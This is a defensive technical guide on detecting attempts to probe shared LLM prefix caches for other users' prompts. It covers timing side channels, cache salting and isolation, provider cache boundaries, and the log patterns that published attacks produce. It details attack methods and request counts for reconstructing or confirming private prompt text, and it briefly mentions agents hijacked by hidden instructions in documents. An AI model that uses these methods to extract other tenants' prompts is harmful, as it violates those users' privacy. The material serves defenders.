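# Detecting Attempts to Probe a Shared LLM Cache for Other Users' Prompts

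## How a shared prompt cache leaks and what probing it means

A large language model (LLM) has to process every token in a prompt, each a word or piece of a word, before it can write the first token of a reply. Many prompts open with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions, a long document, or the earlier turns of a conversation. Companies that serve LLMs therefore store the computation for the opening of one prompt in a prefix cache and reuse it when a later prompt opens the same way. The cache makes replies start sooner and saves money, and most large commercial services and open-source serving programs use one.

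When customers share a prompt cache, a reply that begins unusually fast suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. A customer who has never sent that text can conclude that someone else did. Security researchers call this a timing side channel, meaning that information leaks through how long a system takes, regardless of what it outputs. In this setting, a tenant is a customer, account or user whose data should stay hidden from the others. A probe is a request sent to learn whether a given text is in the cache, rather than to get an answer.

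### How a prefix cache finds a match

Serving a prompt takes two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. During decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), which proposes a defence against cache probing, separates the delay a customer sees into two parts that correspond to these stages. The time to first token (TTFT), measured from sending the request to receiving the first piece of output, consists mostly of queueing and prefill. The gaps between later tokens reflect decode.

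For every token of the prompt, each layer of the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw on the earlier text. The model needs these vectors again for each token it writes, so the server holds them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts their size at roughly one megabyte per token. In a prefix cache, the server keeps these vectors after the request ends, in case another prompt can use them.

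A token's key and value depend on every token before it. In "How do you do?", as Wu and colleagues point out, the two "do"s have different keys and values. Two prompts can therefore share stored keys and values only over a stretch that is identical from the first token. "Help me translate this sentence into English" and "Help me translate this sentence into French" share everything up to the language. If one of them omits "Help me", they share nothing, although almost all the words still match.

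vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, checks for a match in blocks of 16 tokens by default. It computes a hash for each block, a fixed-length fingerprint that in practice no other content produces. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine's design page, the hash covers the tokens in the block together with the hash of the block before it. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the rule for a block size $B$ as

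$$h_0 = H(\text{tokens}_{0..B-1}), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1},\ \text{tokens}_{jB..(j+1)B-1}).$$

Each block's hash is computed partly from the previous block's hash, so changing one token changes the hash of its own block and every block after it. The engine looks up the blocks of a new prompt in order and stops at the first hash it does not find. It stores only full blocks, so a match always ends at a block boundary. In the design page's example, blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The engine reuses eight of them, because only two of the four tokens in the third block match. With 16-token blocks, two long prompts that first differ at token 1,990 share 124 blocks, while two that first differ at token 5 share none.

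When memory runs short, vLLM discards the least recently used cached blocks. A hit, meaning a request whose opening tokens are already in the cache, is therefore evidence that those tokens were used recently. How recently depends on how fast other traffic fills the memory. A miss means the engine had to compute those tokens.

### How large the time difference is

In August 2026 Addagada timed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, under vLLM on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. With a prefix of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the engine had to compute the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was already cached. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. The times came from the server's own counters, so network delay could not distort them. By the same counters, the cache hit rate was only 0.7% in the runs that were supposed to miss. A repeat using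 llama.cpp on an Apple M4, with a 781-token prefix, took 1,861 milliseconds uncached and 173 cached, so the effect is not limited to one engine.

These figures compare a fully cached prefix with a fully uncached one, which is the most favourable case for a prober. Someone who knows a template but guesses one field wrongly will still hit all the blocks before that field. Addagada's gap is a little under a millisecond per block when divided across the 132 full blocks of the longer prefix, so a correct guess that gains only one extra block saves about that much. The shorter prefix also took six milliseconds *longer* than the longer one when cached, so other causes can easily change a reading by more than one block does. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of the problem, also found that the saving from a single block is often too small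 to distinguish from system noise.

A guess is easier to check when more identical text follows the guessed field. If an application writes the customer's name in the first line and then adds two thousand tokens of fixed instructions, a prompt with the right name reuses all of the cached text and a prompt with a wrong name reuses almost none. Addagada notes that putting a tenant identifier near the start of the prompt gives near-total separation between tenants. This holds if outsiders cannot guess the identifier, but a guessable name in the same position makes a correct guess easier to detect.

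The difference in delay between cache hits and misses also depends on conditions on the server. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, measured it across several models and two GPU types. The difference grew with the length of the shared prefix and the size of the model, and it shrank on a faster GPU. At high request rates it nearly vanished, because queueing dominated the delay. For a model with half a billion parameters it was negligible throughout. High load offers operators little protection, since most services have quiet hours.

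Network distance alone does not protect a service either. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed commercial services from the customer's end, using 5,000-token prompts. Where they found caching and could time it this way, the timings separated cache hits from misses with an average precision between 0.71 and 0.90.

### Who shares a cache with whom

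Gu and colleagues distinguish three levels of cache sharing. A per-user cache serves each user only from that user's own earlier prompts. A per-organization cache is shared by everyone in one company or team, and a global cache is shared by all customers of the service. Their audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024 found caching at eight and global sharing at seven. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

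That audit is out of date, because providers had restricted sharing to within an account by November 2026, according to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*. But the users of an account may not all trust each other. A reseller may put many unrelated users behind a single account. An AI agent that handles untrusted documents can pick up hidden instructions in them and send requests that nobody has reviewed, and a thief with a stolen key shares the owner's cache. Operators who run their own engine also have to separate tenants themselves. vLLM can do this with a cache salt, a value mixed into the first block's hash, but the salt is optional.

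Sun and Xiao also tested whether a customer can detect other people's work indirectly, from the timing of unrelated requests. On the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini interfaces, a request's own TTFT clearly differed between a very long prompt and a 64-token one, but the TTFT of requests sent just before and after it did not differ beyond measurement noise. Laboratory deployments have leaked this way, so the result does not apply to every small installation. For a large service, it suggests that a prober has to send the guessed text itself, which leaves that text in the request log.

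Besides timing, Sun and Xiao list two other outlets, which are usage reports that show how many prompt tokens came from the cache and lower charges for those tokens on bills. If these figures count cross-tenant hits (hits on blocks that a different customer's request created), a prober doesn't need to measure response times.

### The travel assistant

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache*, an April 2025 post for developers, gives the standard example. A travel application puts the same 30 tokens of instructions before every customer's request. User A asks it to "build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August". User B later sends four requests with the same wording except for the place and month: Atlanta in June, then Orlando in June, July and August. The first Orlando request comes back faster than the Atlanta one because the cache already holds the sentence as far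 as "Orlando". The August request is faster still. Without having seen User A's prompt, User B can now suspect that someone has been planning an August trip to Orlando.

The post says that it simplifies how caches store text in blocks, which matters to anyone judging a real log. The customer's sentence is about ten tokens long and follows 30 tokens of instructions. By a rough count, the city and month both fall in the third 16-token block, along with the start of whatever the application appends next. So in vLLM, "Orlando in June" would match no further than "Atlanta in June". Only a request with the right city and month could match the third block, and only if the text filling the rest of the block also matched. In this application, that text is today's date, followed by a list of local events for the chosen city and month. Two customers who ask the same thing on the same day would match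 through the end of the events list, and that longer match might make the difference in time noticeable.

The July request has a second complication. User B's June request has already put "Orlando in" into the cache, so the July reply should be about as fast as the June one, and it would be fast even if User A did not exist. Sun and Xiao call this cache pollution. The first probe for a text stores that text, and repeats then hit regardless of what anyone else did, until the engine evicts the blocks. A log of hits that doesn't record who created each block will mix User B's hits on User B's own text with the hits that reveal something about User A.

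NVIDIA adds a variant in which User B types a line that the application normally writes itself, such as "Today's date is March 1st". A hit with that date but not with the previous day's shows when the other customer asked. The same applies to anything the application fetches for a user, including records that only that user is allowed to see. Pennas and colleagues describe a customer-support tool that places the customer's name and account number in a hidden preamble, where an attacker could find them by guessing likely names.

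### Caches that match in other ways

vLLM's block cache is one of four designs that Addagada separates by what counts as a match. SGLang, another open-source engine, uses a radix tree, a branching index in which prompts with a common opening share a trunk and split where they differ. *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced the design, describes it as a map from token sequences to their KV tensors. The documentation of SGLang gives a default page size of one token, so a match can end at any token. In the travel example this restores the partial credit that 16-token blocks remove: the right city lengthens the match even when the month is wrong.

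An exact-response cache stores finished answers and returns one only when the whole request matches an earlier one. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes such a cache for its AI Gateway. The cache key is a hash of the provider, the endpoint, the model, the customer's authentication header and the full request body. Because the key includes the header, customers with different credentials do not share answers by default, though a developer can override the key.

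Semantic caches also store finished answers, but they match requests by meaning. The cache turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns a stored answer if an earlier embedding is close enough. Song and colleagues note that such a cache can treat "recommend a comedy movie" and a differently worded request for comedy suggestions as the same request. A prober therefore does not need the victim's exact wording. Adding a salt to the hash does not help, because it does not change the distance between embeddings. The operator has to keep a separate index for each tenant, as a sample configuration from Microsoft does by subscription.

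When there is a hit, block caches and radix trees skip part of the prefill but still run the model. Exact-response and semantic caches skip the model altogether, so a hit can save far more time. Monitoring rules that depend on shared opening tokens apply only to block caches and radix trees.

### What a prober may want, and what it costs

Probing can have different goals, and the number of requests it takes varies enormously between them. Addagada sorts the goals roughly as follows, with request counts for a block cache like vLLM's.

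| Goal | What the prober already has | Requests needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct unknown text | Nothing, or only the opening | About $10^{83}$ for one block of 16 tokens |
| Reconstruct one field | The template around the field | One per possible value: $10^8$ for an eight-digit account number |
| Identify which of several candidates someone sent | The list of candidates | One per candidate |
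| Confirm one value | The value and the text around it | One |
| Run through a list | The list | One per entry |

The figure in the first row is the model family's vocabulary size, about 152,000 tokens, raised to the sixteenth power, because a block matches only if all sixteen tokens are right. Addagada gives the general number of guesses as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the unknown text's length. That is too high for long texts, because a prober who has found one block can then guess the next one separately, so the exponent should be the block size. When the cache matches single tokens, each token takes at most as many guesses as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and ordinary language is so predictable that Song and colleagues needed only about 111 requests per token on average. The current version of vLLM no longer permits one-token blocks, but SGLang still does by default.

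Published success rates are hard to compare for the same reason, and attacks can even be misclassified. Addagada classifies the attack by Wu and colleagues as identification, which means choosing among known prompts, but their paper describes reconstructing a prompt one token at a time. The attack uses the order in which the server returns replies, which depended on a scheduling policy that favoured longer matches. SGLang now lists first-come, first-served as its default policy.

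A prober who knows the application's prompt template has far fewer combinations to search. Suppose a bank's assistant sends the model "Show transactions for account" followed by a number and a month. Any customer can learn that wording because it is part of the application's interface. The prober then doesn't have to guess the fifteen or so tokens around the number, which cuts the search from $10^{83}$ combinations to the $10^8$ possible account numbers. Knowing the digits for the branch or issuer leaves between $10^4$ and $10^6$. Larger blocks do not help, because the extra tokens are template text that the prober can copy. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this kind of attack on a medical question-answering system with a fixed template, recovering the exact disease in 62% of cases but the exact symptoms in only 13.5%.

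Addagada's survey of where tenants share prefixes reaches a similar conclusion. Long conversations produce the most reuse, but a conversation normally extends its own history, so it hits only its owner's blocks. Free-form chats from different users rarely match, while forms and filled-in templates match on every token except the sensitive one.

For the travel assistant, fifty plausible cities and twelve months make 600 combinations. If the cache matches 16-token blocks and one block holds both fields, someone probing it might have to try all 600. If it uses a radix tree that matches single tokens, they could find the city and the month separately, in at most 62 requests. Someone who only wants to know whether a particular colleague's trip to Orlando in August is in the cache needs one request.

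Confirmation is hard to defend against because a single probe can be enough. Sun and Xiao rate a single probe from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), and the rating reached 0.98 in their unprotected test cluster. Confirmation is also useful when the text is public. A hit on a published system prompt or a well-known document shows that somebody used it and roughly when, which is enough to follow a person's activity or estimate how widely an application is used. Without reconstructing any tokens of a prompt, a prober can test a list of account numbers to learn which customers a bank's assistant has recently served.

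Reconstruction is more conspicuous. Yan and Zhang observe that each probe returns a few bits at most, while a secret worth stealing contains many more. A random eight-digit number, for example, holds about 27 bits. To recover it by probing, an attacker has to send many different continuations of the same opening, which appear in the cache's index as an unusual number of new branches under one prefix. Yan and Zhang argue that benign users of that prefix do not produce this pattern. Their argument applies to reconstruction and to long lists of guesses, but it does not help detect a single well-aimed request.

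NVIDIA's post ends by advising operators to watch for repeated queries with minor variations, large volumes of near-duplicate prompts (requests that share almost all their text), and "latency-sensitive probing", and to combine rate limits with anomaly detection. It gives no thresholds or tests. Legitimate traffic can match the first two patterns. A travel site's customers may try June, July and August in turn, and a company that runs one template over ten thousand invoices sends near-duplicates all day. Latency-sensitive probing is even harder to identify, because the server cannot see whether a client is measuring response times. To follow the advice, an operator has to decide how similar two requests must be to count as variations, how many of them in what period are too many, and how many innocent accounts an alarm can flag before people start ignoring it.

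## Isolating the cache first and listing what is still shared

Cache isolation, which prevents one tenant's requests from hitting another tenant's entries, leaves an operator with far fewer of these judgements to make. A monitor needs several requests to detect a pattern, but an attacker can confirm a guess with just one. Isolation protects against even that first request because there is no cross-tenant hit to find. It also removes most of the ambiguous cases. A company that sends ten thousand near-identical invoices to an isolated cache can learn only about its own invoices, so nobody has to decide whether its traffic looks like probing.

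Clearing the cache at the end of each session is a weaker defence than isolating it, and in Addagada's simulation it still let two of the published attacks succeed in 19.5% and 9.8% of trials. Yan and Zhang tested isolation by running three attacks against a real SGLang server. With no defence, the most successful attack recovered 92.4% of its targets on a 14-billion-parameter model. With a separate cache or a separate salt per tenant, no attack recovered more than 1% of its targets on any of the three models they tested.

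### Salts, separate trees and separate indexes

In a block cache, the usual tool is the cache salt. Because block hashes are chained, a salt in the first block changes all of them, and two tenants with different salts never produce the same hash for the same text. Addagada derives the salt for tenant $p$ from a secret that stays on the server:

$$\sigma_p = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{secret},\ \text{tenant}_p), \qquad h_0 = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, \text{tokens}_{0..B-1}).$$

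HMAC is a keyed hash, and $\|$ joins the two values end to end. Nobody without the key $K$ can work out a tenant's salt from the tenant's name. The calculation adds about 1.3 microseconds per request.

vLLM takes the salt from a field in the request, `cache_salt`, and lets any requests with the same salt share entries. The gateway that authenticates customers therefore has to set this field itself and discard whatever value a customer sent. If it doesn't, a customer who guesses another customer's salt joins that customer's cache. The hash function matters too. vLLM has used SHA-256 by default since version 0.11. It also offers a faster non-cryptographic hash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

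The timing leak in vLLM has an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists every version before 0.9.0 as affected. The entry can mislead an operator because vLLM's remedy, the salt, is optional. A server running a current version without salts passes a vulnerability scan but still shares its cache among all its users.

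For SGLang's radix tree, Addagada gives each tenant a separate root, so no two tenants share a branch. An exact-response cache can put the salt in front of its key. A salt has no effect in a semantic cache, so each tenant needs a separate index. Addagada did not test separate indexes.

### Salting from the point where prompts diverge

A salt in the first block also stops tenants from sharing text that is the same for everyone, such as an application's standing instructions. Addagada proposes leaving those opening blocks unsalted and adding the salt at block $k$, the first block that contains anything specific to a tenant:

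$$h_k = H(\sigma_p \,\|\, h_{k-1},\ \text{tokens}_k),$$

with every other block hashed as usual. The chain carries the salt into all later blocks. If the first private token is at position $i$, counting from zero, then $k = \lfloor i/B \rfloor$. The travel assistant has 30 tokens of instructions, so with 16-token blocks $k$ is 1. The first block stays shared, and the server recomputes the other 14 tokens of instructions for each tenant because they are in the same block as the customer's first words.

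The saving is much larger with a long template. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, Addagada estimates a TTFT of 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 with everything cached and 149.6 with nothing cached. That keeps 92.8% of the benefit of full sharing, but the estimate falls to 62.6% with 1,500 shared tokens. Addagada extrapolated both percentages from timings of fully cached and fully uncached prompts and has not run the scheme. vLLM has no setting for placing the salt after the first block.

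*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is further evidence that splitting at this point adds little cost. It studied relays, which pass customers' requests on to model providers. In a replay of 5,713 request events, separating customers only after the public part of each prompt raised the modelled cost by 1.7 to 2.5%.

The unsalted blocks don't help a prober tell one customer of an application from another, because every candidate prompt hits them equally. Addagada concludes from this that they give a prober nothing, but a hit on the application's instructions still shows that someone is using it. Addagada also notes that such instructions often contain proprietary policies and tool definitions. It seems safest to leave unsalted only text that the operator would be willing to publish.

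### How far each provider shares

Customers of a hosted service cannot set the salt, so they have to rely on the provider's cache boundary. OpenAI does not share caches between organizations or between regions where it processes data. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the boundary for Claude models depends on where the customer buys access. Microsoft's *prompt caching* covers OpenAI models on Azure, and Google Cloud's *prompt caching* covers the Claude models that Google hosts, but not Gemini.

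| Service | Requests that can share entries | How long entries last | Documented by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Same organization and processing region | At least 30 minutes or 12 hours on GPT-5.6 and later; from minutes to 24 hours on older models | OpenAI |
| Claude on Anthropic's API, Claude Platform on AWS or Microsoft Foundry | Same workspace | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour | Anthropic |
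| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Same organization | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Same organization, according to Anthropic; same project, according to Google | At least 5 minutes or 1 hour | Anthropic, Google Cloud |
| Azure OpenAI | Same subscription | Usually 5 to 10 idle minutes, at most an hour; up to 24 hours with extended retention | Microsoft |
| vLLM with default settings | Everyone who uses the server | Until the engine needs the memory | vLLM |

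Google gives a narrower cache boundary than Anthropic does for the same models. A customer who keeps confidential work in separate projects should assume the wider boundary until a test shows otherwise. A company that moves from Anthropic's API to Bedrock loses the cache separation between its workspaces, even if its prompts stay the same.

The lifetimes matter for monitoring because they limit how far back a cache hit can reveal activity. Entries that last five minutes can reveal only recent activity, while entries that last 12 hours can reveal a day's work.

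### What isolation costs

vLLM describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". That is true of the hash calculation, but not of the sharing that tenants lose. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, compared a cache shared by everyone with one divided by user. Dividing it raised TTFT by 2.3 to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

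The caching benefit lost through isolation depends mostly on how much text the users have in common. Chu and colleagues measured reuse between different users at 9.45% in a set of multi-turn chats, 25.49% in ShareGPT conversations, and 63.10% in Prompt Multitasks. In the multi-turn chats, users reused their own text far more (31.47%), and isolation preserves that reuse. In Prompt Multitasks, users reused none of their own text, so isolation would remove all the benefit of caching.

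Other measurements vary just as widely. Yan and Zhang found that isolation raised the median TTFT by 44 to 46% on their 14-billion-parameter model. Sun and Xiao found that isolation by account kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing when requests mostly continued their own account's conversations, and 80.2% when accounts drew on common documents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CACHEPRUNE* that a 10,000-token prompt can take up to 14 times as long to produce its first token without sharing. An operator can learn more from its own logs than from these figures by measuring the share of prompt tokens that came from blocks a different tenant created.

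Isolation also uses memory, because each tenant needs its own copy of the common text. At roughly a megabyte per token, a 2,000-token set of instructions takes about two gigabytes. Forty tenants' copies would fill an otherwise empty 80-gigabyte GPU.

Isolating only sensitive text lets users keep sharing the rest of the cache. SafeKV, built by Chu and colleagues, keeps each new block private until a classifier judges it safe to share. CachePrune makes the same decision token by token. In the CachePrune paper, a standard detector of personal data marked only 0.2% of the tokens in a set of search-based prompts as sensitive, which leaves a lot of text to share. But sensitive text that the detector misses can still leak through the shared cache. When Yan and Zhang attacked SafeKV, up to 2% of attempts succeeded, in cases where its classifier had mistaken a sensitive prefix for a public one. A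 detector of personal data also doesn't protect public text when the fact that someone used it is revealing.

### Sharing the work but hiding the hit

Two designs from November 2026 keep one cache for everyone and delay replies so that a hit looks like a miss. The GPU still skips repeated computation, but customers don't get faster replies.

Isonomy, by Sun and Xiao, isolates every request by default, even from others in the same account. If a request hits text that only outsiders have cached, the server uses the hit but holds the reply until it would have been ready without the hit. That time is hard to work out in a cluster because routers tend to send a request to the machine that already holds its prefix, so without the hit the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy works out which machine would have been chosen if the outsiders' entries did not exist, predicts when that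 machine would have finished, and adds some randomness to the release time. When Sun and Xiao instead based the delay on the machine that served the hit, probes could again detect hits.

With Isonomy's full design, a single probe rated at most 0.07 on the scale where an unprotected cluster reached 0.98. Throughput was 98.4% of full sharing's in one comparison, against 94.5% with isolation by account, and 97.7% against 80.2% in another. But on eight machines, the median reply to a request that hit the cache came 0.28 seconds later than under open sharing. Isonomy also reports and bills a hidden hit as a miss, because the delay would not hide the hit if the usage report showed the cached tokens.

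Isonomy's protection depends on customers being unable to notice each other's load, and the operator of a small installation would have to test whether this holds. The Isonomy prototype also covers only machines dedicated to prefill.

Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, delays replies only after it detects signs of probing. The operator marks some prefixes as sensitive, and the gateway keeps a score for each user on each of those prefixes. A continuation that nobody has sent before adds one point, repeats add nothing, and the score decays over time. By default, the first new continuation gets a reply at normal speed, but a second one soon afterwards pushes the score over the limit. The gateway then delays that user's replies under the prefix to match a slow cache miss, shifting the whole token stream so that the gaps between tokens stay natural. After two quick guesses, the score takes about 138 idle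 seconds to fall back to the limit.

The success rate of all three attacks fell to 0.4% or less. Median TTFT on public traffic stayed within 1.5% of an undefended server's, and under heavy load Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as isolation did. Yan and Zhang also built a version for semantic caches. It counts how many distinct subjects a user asks about in one region of meaning, and it reduced the attacks' success rate to roughly that of guessing.

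The free first request is a serious gap because a prober needs only one request to confirm a value. A prober with ten authenticated accounts would get ten such requests. The operator can set the allowance to zero, but then every request under a sensitive prefix waits. In Yan and Zhang's test, this raised the typical TTFT from about 150 to 417 milliseconds. The default setting would also delay a doctor who asks two different questions about one patient's record in quick succession, but only by about a quarter of a second.

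Isonomy or plain isolation is the better choice for an operator worried about single, well-aimed requests. Mirage suits an operator who is mainly worried about reconstruction and needs to keep sharing the cache. Isonomy and Mirage are both research prototypes, so most operators will use salts for now.

### Where sharing survives

Every boundary in the provider table separates accounts or parts of accounts. An application that serves thousands of people through one OpenAI organization is a single tenant to OpenAI, so its users can hit each other's cache entries. OpenAI lets developers attach a `prompt_cache_key` to each request and recommends a separate key per customer to help prevent "cache-hit probing". For models from GPT-5.6 onward, it describes the keys as a way to keep "cache accounting" separate. Because that term refers to reported tokens and billing, an application that relies on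 the keys should also check response times.

Developers can also keep customers' text out of the cache. With explicit breakpoints, Anthropic stores only the prefix that ends at a marker the developer has placed, and OpenAI's newer models have an explicit-only mode that works similarly. If the marker comes right after the common instructions, the cache holds no customer text for anyone to hit. The application then pays to reprocess each conversation at every turn. Azure OpenAI users cannot turn caching off.

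Gateways and resellers create the same problem on a larger scale because they often send all their customers' requests to the provider under one credential, even though each customer has a separate key. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested this in late 2025 with OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models. Two accounts that called OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly could not hit each other's cache entries, but all three providers showed sharing when the accounts went through OpenRouter. Every request from the second account hit on Groq, and 4.8% did on OpenAI. Isolation returned when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

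KeyPooling shows that the pattern is common. Sun and colleagues ran five open-source gateways, and none tied customers to separate provider credentials by default. With a shared credential, all five exposed one customer's cache hits to another, on both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the researchers found hits across accounts for 12 of 28 model labels, which accounted for 33.7% of the token volume. On one live route, they recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted.

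Providers' minimum prompt lengths for caching don't prevent this. OpenAI only caches prompts of at least 1,024 tokens on its current models, but coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor put public instructions longer than that before any private text.

A gateway cannot always isolate its customers by buying more accounts, because Anthropic limits each organization to 100 workspaces and OpenAI does not sell extra organizations through self-service. A gateway with more than a hundred customers will therefore have some who share a cache boundary, unless it can tag each customer's requests with a separate identifier that the provider uses in every cache lookup. A fallback to another provider, a format converter or a second gateway further along the route can still drop that identifier, and then the customers share a cache again.

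### Checking that isolation works

The basic test is to send the same long prompt from two test tenants and see whether the second one hits. Sun and colleagues use four requests, with fresh random text so that no real customer's prompt can match. Tenant A sends the text, tenant B sends the same text, A sends it again, and B sends something unrelated. For each reply the tester notes how many prompt tokens came from the cache. With $h$ standing for the cached count, the results to look for are:

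| A sends text | B sends same text | A repeats | B sends other text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $h$ | 0 | No sharing seen on this route |
| 0 | $h$ | $h$ | 0 | B can hit A's entries |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing usable was cached, so the test shows nothing |

A repeats its request to confirm that the server stored the text and has not evicted it, since otherwise B would miss even if the cache were shared. B also sends an unrelated request to check that the counter does not report every request as a hit.

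The counts should come from the server wherever possible. vLLM keeps a running total, `prefix_cache_hits_total`, which Addagada used to check that supposedly uncached requests were uncached. Other traffic also raises this total, so the test needs an otherwise idle server or a cached-token count for each request. On hosted services, the usage report gives the count as `cached_tokens` at OpenAI and Azure and `cache_read_input_tokens` at Anthropic.

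A test that measures only latency can miss sharing. In Fahey's test of Groq through OpenRouter, the difference in response times was too weak to pass his statistical threshold, although the usage reports showed that every request from the second account had hit the cache. When he called Groq directly from one account, hits were slower than misses on average, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. Timing is still worth recording as a second check, because it was the only evidence of sharing on Fireworks, which reported no cached tokens in that test. Designs like Isonomy and Mirage deliberately allow hits between tenants, so the server's counters will show them. For these designs, the test has to cover the response times, usage reports and bills that the customer can see.

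One test that finds no sharing is weak evidence on a service with many machines, because B's request may have gone to a machine that didn't hold the text. At the 4.8% rate that Fahey saw on OpenAI, a single pair of requests would miss the sharing 95 times out of 100. An operator would need 61 pairs, each with new text, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The test also has to cover every route a request can take, including retries and fallbacks, and the operator should repeat it after any change to the gateway.

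### What is left to monitor

Hits between people who should not learn about each other can still occur wherever isolation is absent or stops short. An operator's list will usually include several of these:

- Opening blocks that the operator leaves unsalted on purpose, and everything cached by tenants who have been given a common salt.
- End users of an application that calls a provider through one account. Only the application knows which user sent each request, so it has to keep the log.
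- Workspaces of one organization on Amazon Bedrock, and possibly projects on Google Cloud.
- Customers whom a gateway sends to a provider under one credential. The gateway knows the customer and receives the cached-token count, while the provider sees a single account.
- Requests that arrive without a salt, for example from an old client, a batch job or a fallback route.
- Semantic and exact-response caches that use one index or one set of keys for everybody.
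- Text that a classifier has wrongly marked as safe to share, and the first undelayed request under a prefix that Mirage protects.
- AI agents and holders of stolen keys inside a single tenant, where no boundary between tenants applies.

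## Request patterns that can signal probing

Where tenants still share a cache, the request log is the place to look for probing. Most published attacks needed dozens to thousands of requests, enough to form patterns. Ordinary customers produce nearly all of the same patterns, so an operator has to know how each one could help a prober before judging how suspicious it is.

### Why repeating a request reveals little

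Because of cache pollution, only the first of several identical requests can reveal anything about other tenants. According to Sun and Xiao's work on Isonomy, sending the copies almost simultaneously does not avoid the problem.

A prober who repeats a wrong guess will hit their own cached copy, which makes the guess look correct. The attack by Zheng and colleagues therefore tries a different value after every miss, so guessing appears in a log as a series of prompts with small variations. Exact repeats suggest that someone is measuring how fast hits and misses are on the service, or that a client is retrying.

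An attacker can learn something new by repeating a request once the earlier copy has left the cache. Someone who wants to know whether a rival firm is working with a certain public document could send that document once a day, and each request would be a new test. A counter that covers only the last hour would never include more than one of these requests.

PromptPeek, the attack by Wu and colleagues, also repeats requests, but it does so to check whether the target prompt is still cached. It occasionally resends an old failed guess. If the cache no longer holds that guess, it has probably dropped the target prompt too, because the target is older, and the attack switches to another prompt. In the log, the old failed guess reappears among much newer ones.

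### Guesses that vary, step and grow

For each token it tries to recover, PromptPeek sends a separate request per candidate. The log shows these as a group of requests that have the same opening and differ only in the last token. When a candidate matches, the requests in the next group keep it and are one token longer. The same attack therefore produces near-duplicates within each group and growing prompts across groups.

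On a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, Wu and colleagues needed an average of 306 guesses per token when they knew nothing about the prompt, 148 when they knew the template and wanted the user's input, and 35 when they knew the input and wanted the template. On an older Llama 2 model, the averages ranged from 18 to 212, depending on the type of prompt and what the attacker knew.

These averages are a poor basis for an alert threshold because more than 90% of the tokens took fewer than ten guesses, while a few rare ones took thousands. The first token of "Frankish", for example, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some. In one health template, 60 guesses were enough to recover a user's gender, age, weight and height. A rule that triggers only after 148 requests per token would miss that attack.

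Better guesses also reduce the number of requests an attacker needs. *OptiLeak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on text from the victim's field to propose candidates. On financial prompts, the average fell from 241 requests per token to 19, and the share of prompts recovered within 500 requests rose from 2% to 88%. Across three sets of medical and financial prompts, the trained model needed between 19 and 209 requests per token. On biomedical questions, however, a model trained on finance needed 967 requests per token, compared with 629 without training. An operator should therefore expect the fewest requests from someone who knows the victim's field, such as a colleague or a competitor.

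The pattern also depends on the size of the units in which the cache shares text. Song and colleagues tested a version of SGLang's cache that shares text only in units of several tokens. Increasing the unit from one token to four raised the number of requests per token from 215 to 471 and cut the share of tokens recovered from 91.5% to 49%. Larger units make this kind of probing easier to see because the prompts grow in bigger steps and each step needs more guesses.

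When the prober knows the template, the guesses vary one field at a time instead. Zheng and colleagues attacked a medical form with six fields: age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration and chief complaint. A log of their attack would show the age changing from request to request until one value hits. The age then stays fixed while the gender changes, and so on down the form. With no limits on time or volume, the method that needed the fewest attempts averaged about 2,900 per form, though the number varied widely between forms. With realistic limits, the average fell to about 1,100.

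While this attack tests one field, it fills the later fields with random values. The requests therefore differ in more than one field, and a measure that compares whole prompts may rate them as rather different. The position of the first difference is a better sign of probing, because it stays in one place for a run of requests and then moves to the right.

An attacker who tests a list of candidate documents may send no near-duplicate requests. Song and colleagues built a document summariser that sent all its users' files to DeepSeek under one account. They checked which of 200 documents another user had recently submitted, sending each document once, and were right 89% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The documents were between 12,000 and 24,000 tokens long and had little in common, so in the log the probing would look like one user summarising many long files.

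### Calibration and reference requests

Response times drift with server load, so a prober may want to compare each guess with a fresh cache miss. Song and colleagues sent a reference request, a known text ending in a rare token, alongside each guess and timed both ten times. They needed 5.57 guesses per token on average, and each guess took 20 requests, so recovering a token took about 111 requests. The longest prompt they recovered had 81 tokens and took 513 guesses, or 10,260 requests. In a log, this looks like two interleaved series: guesses that keep changing and reference requests that stay almost the same.

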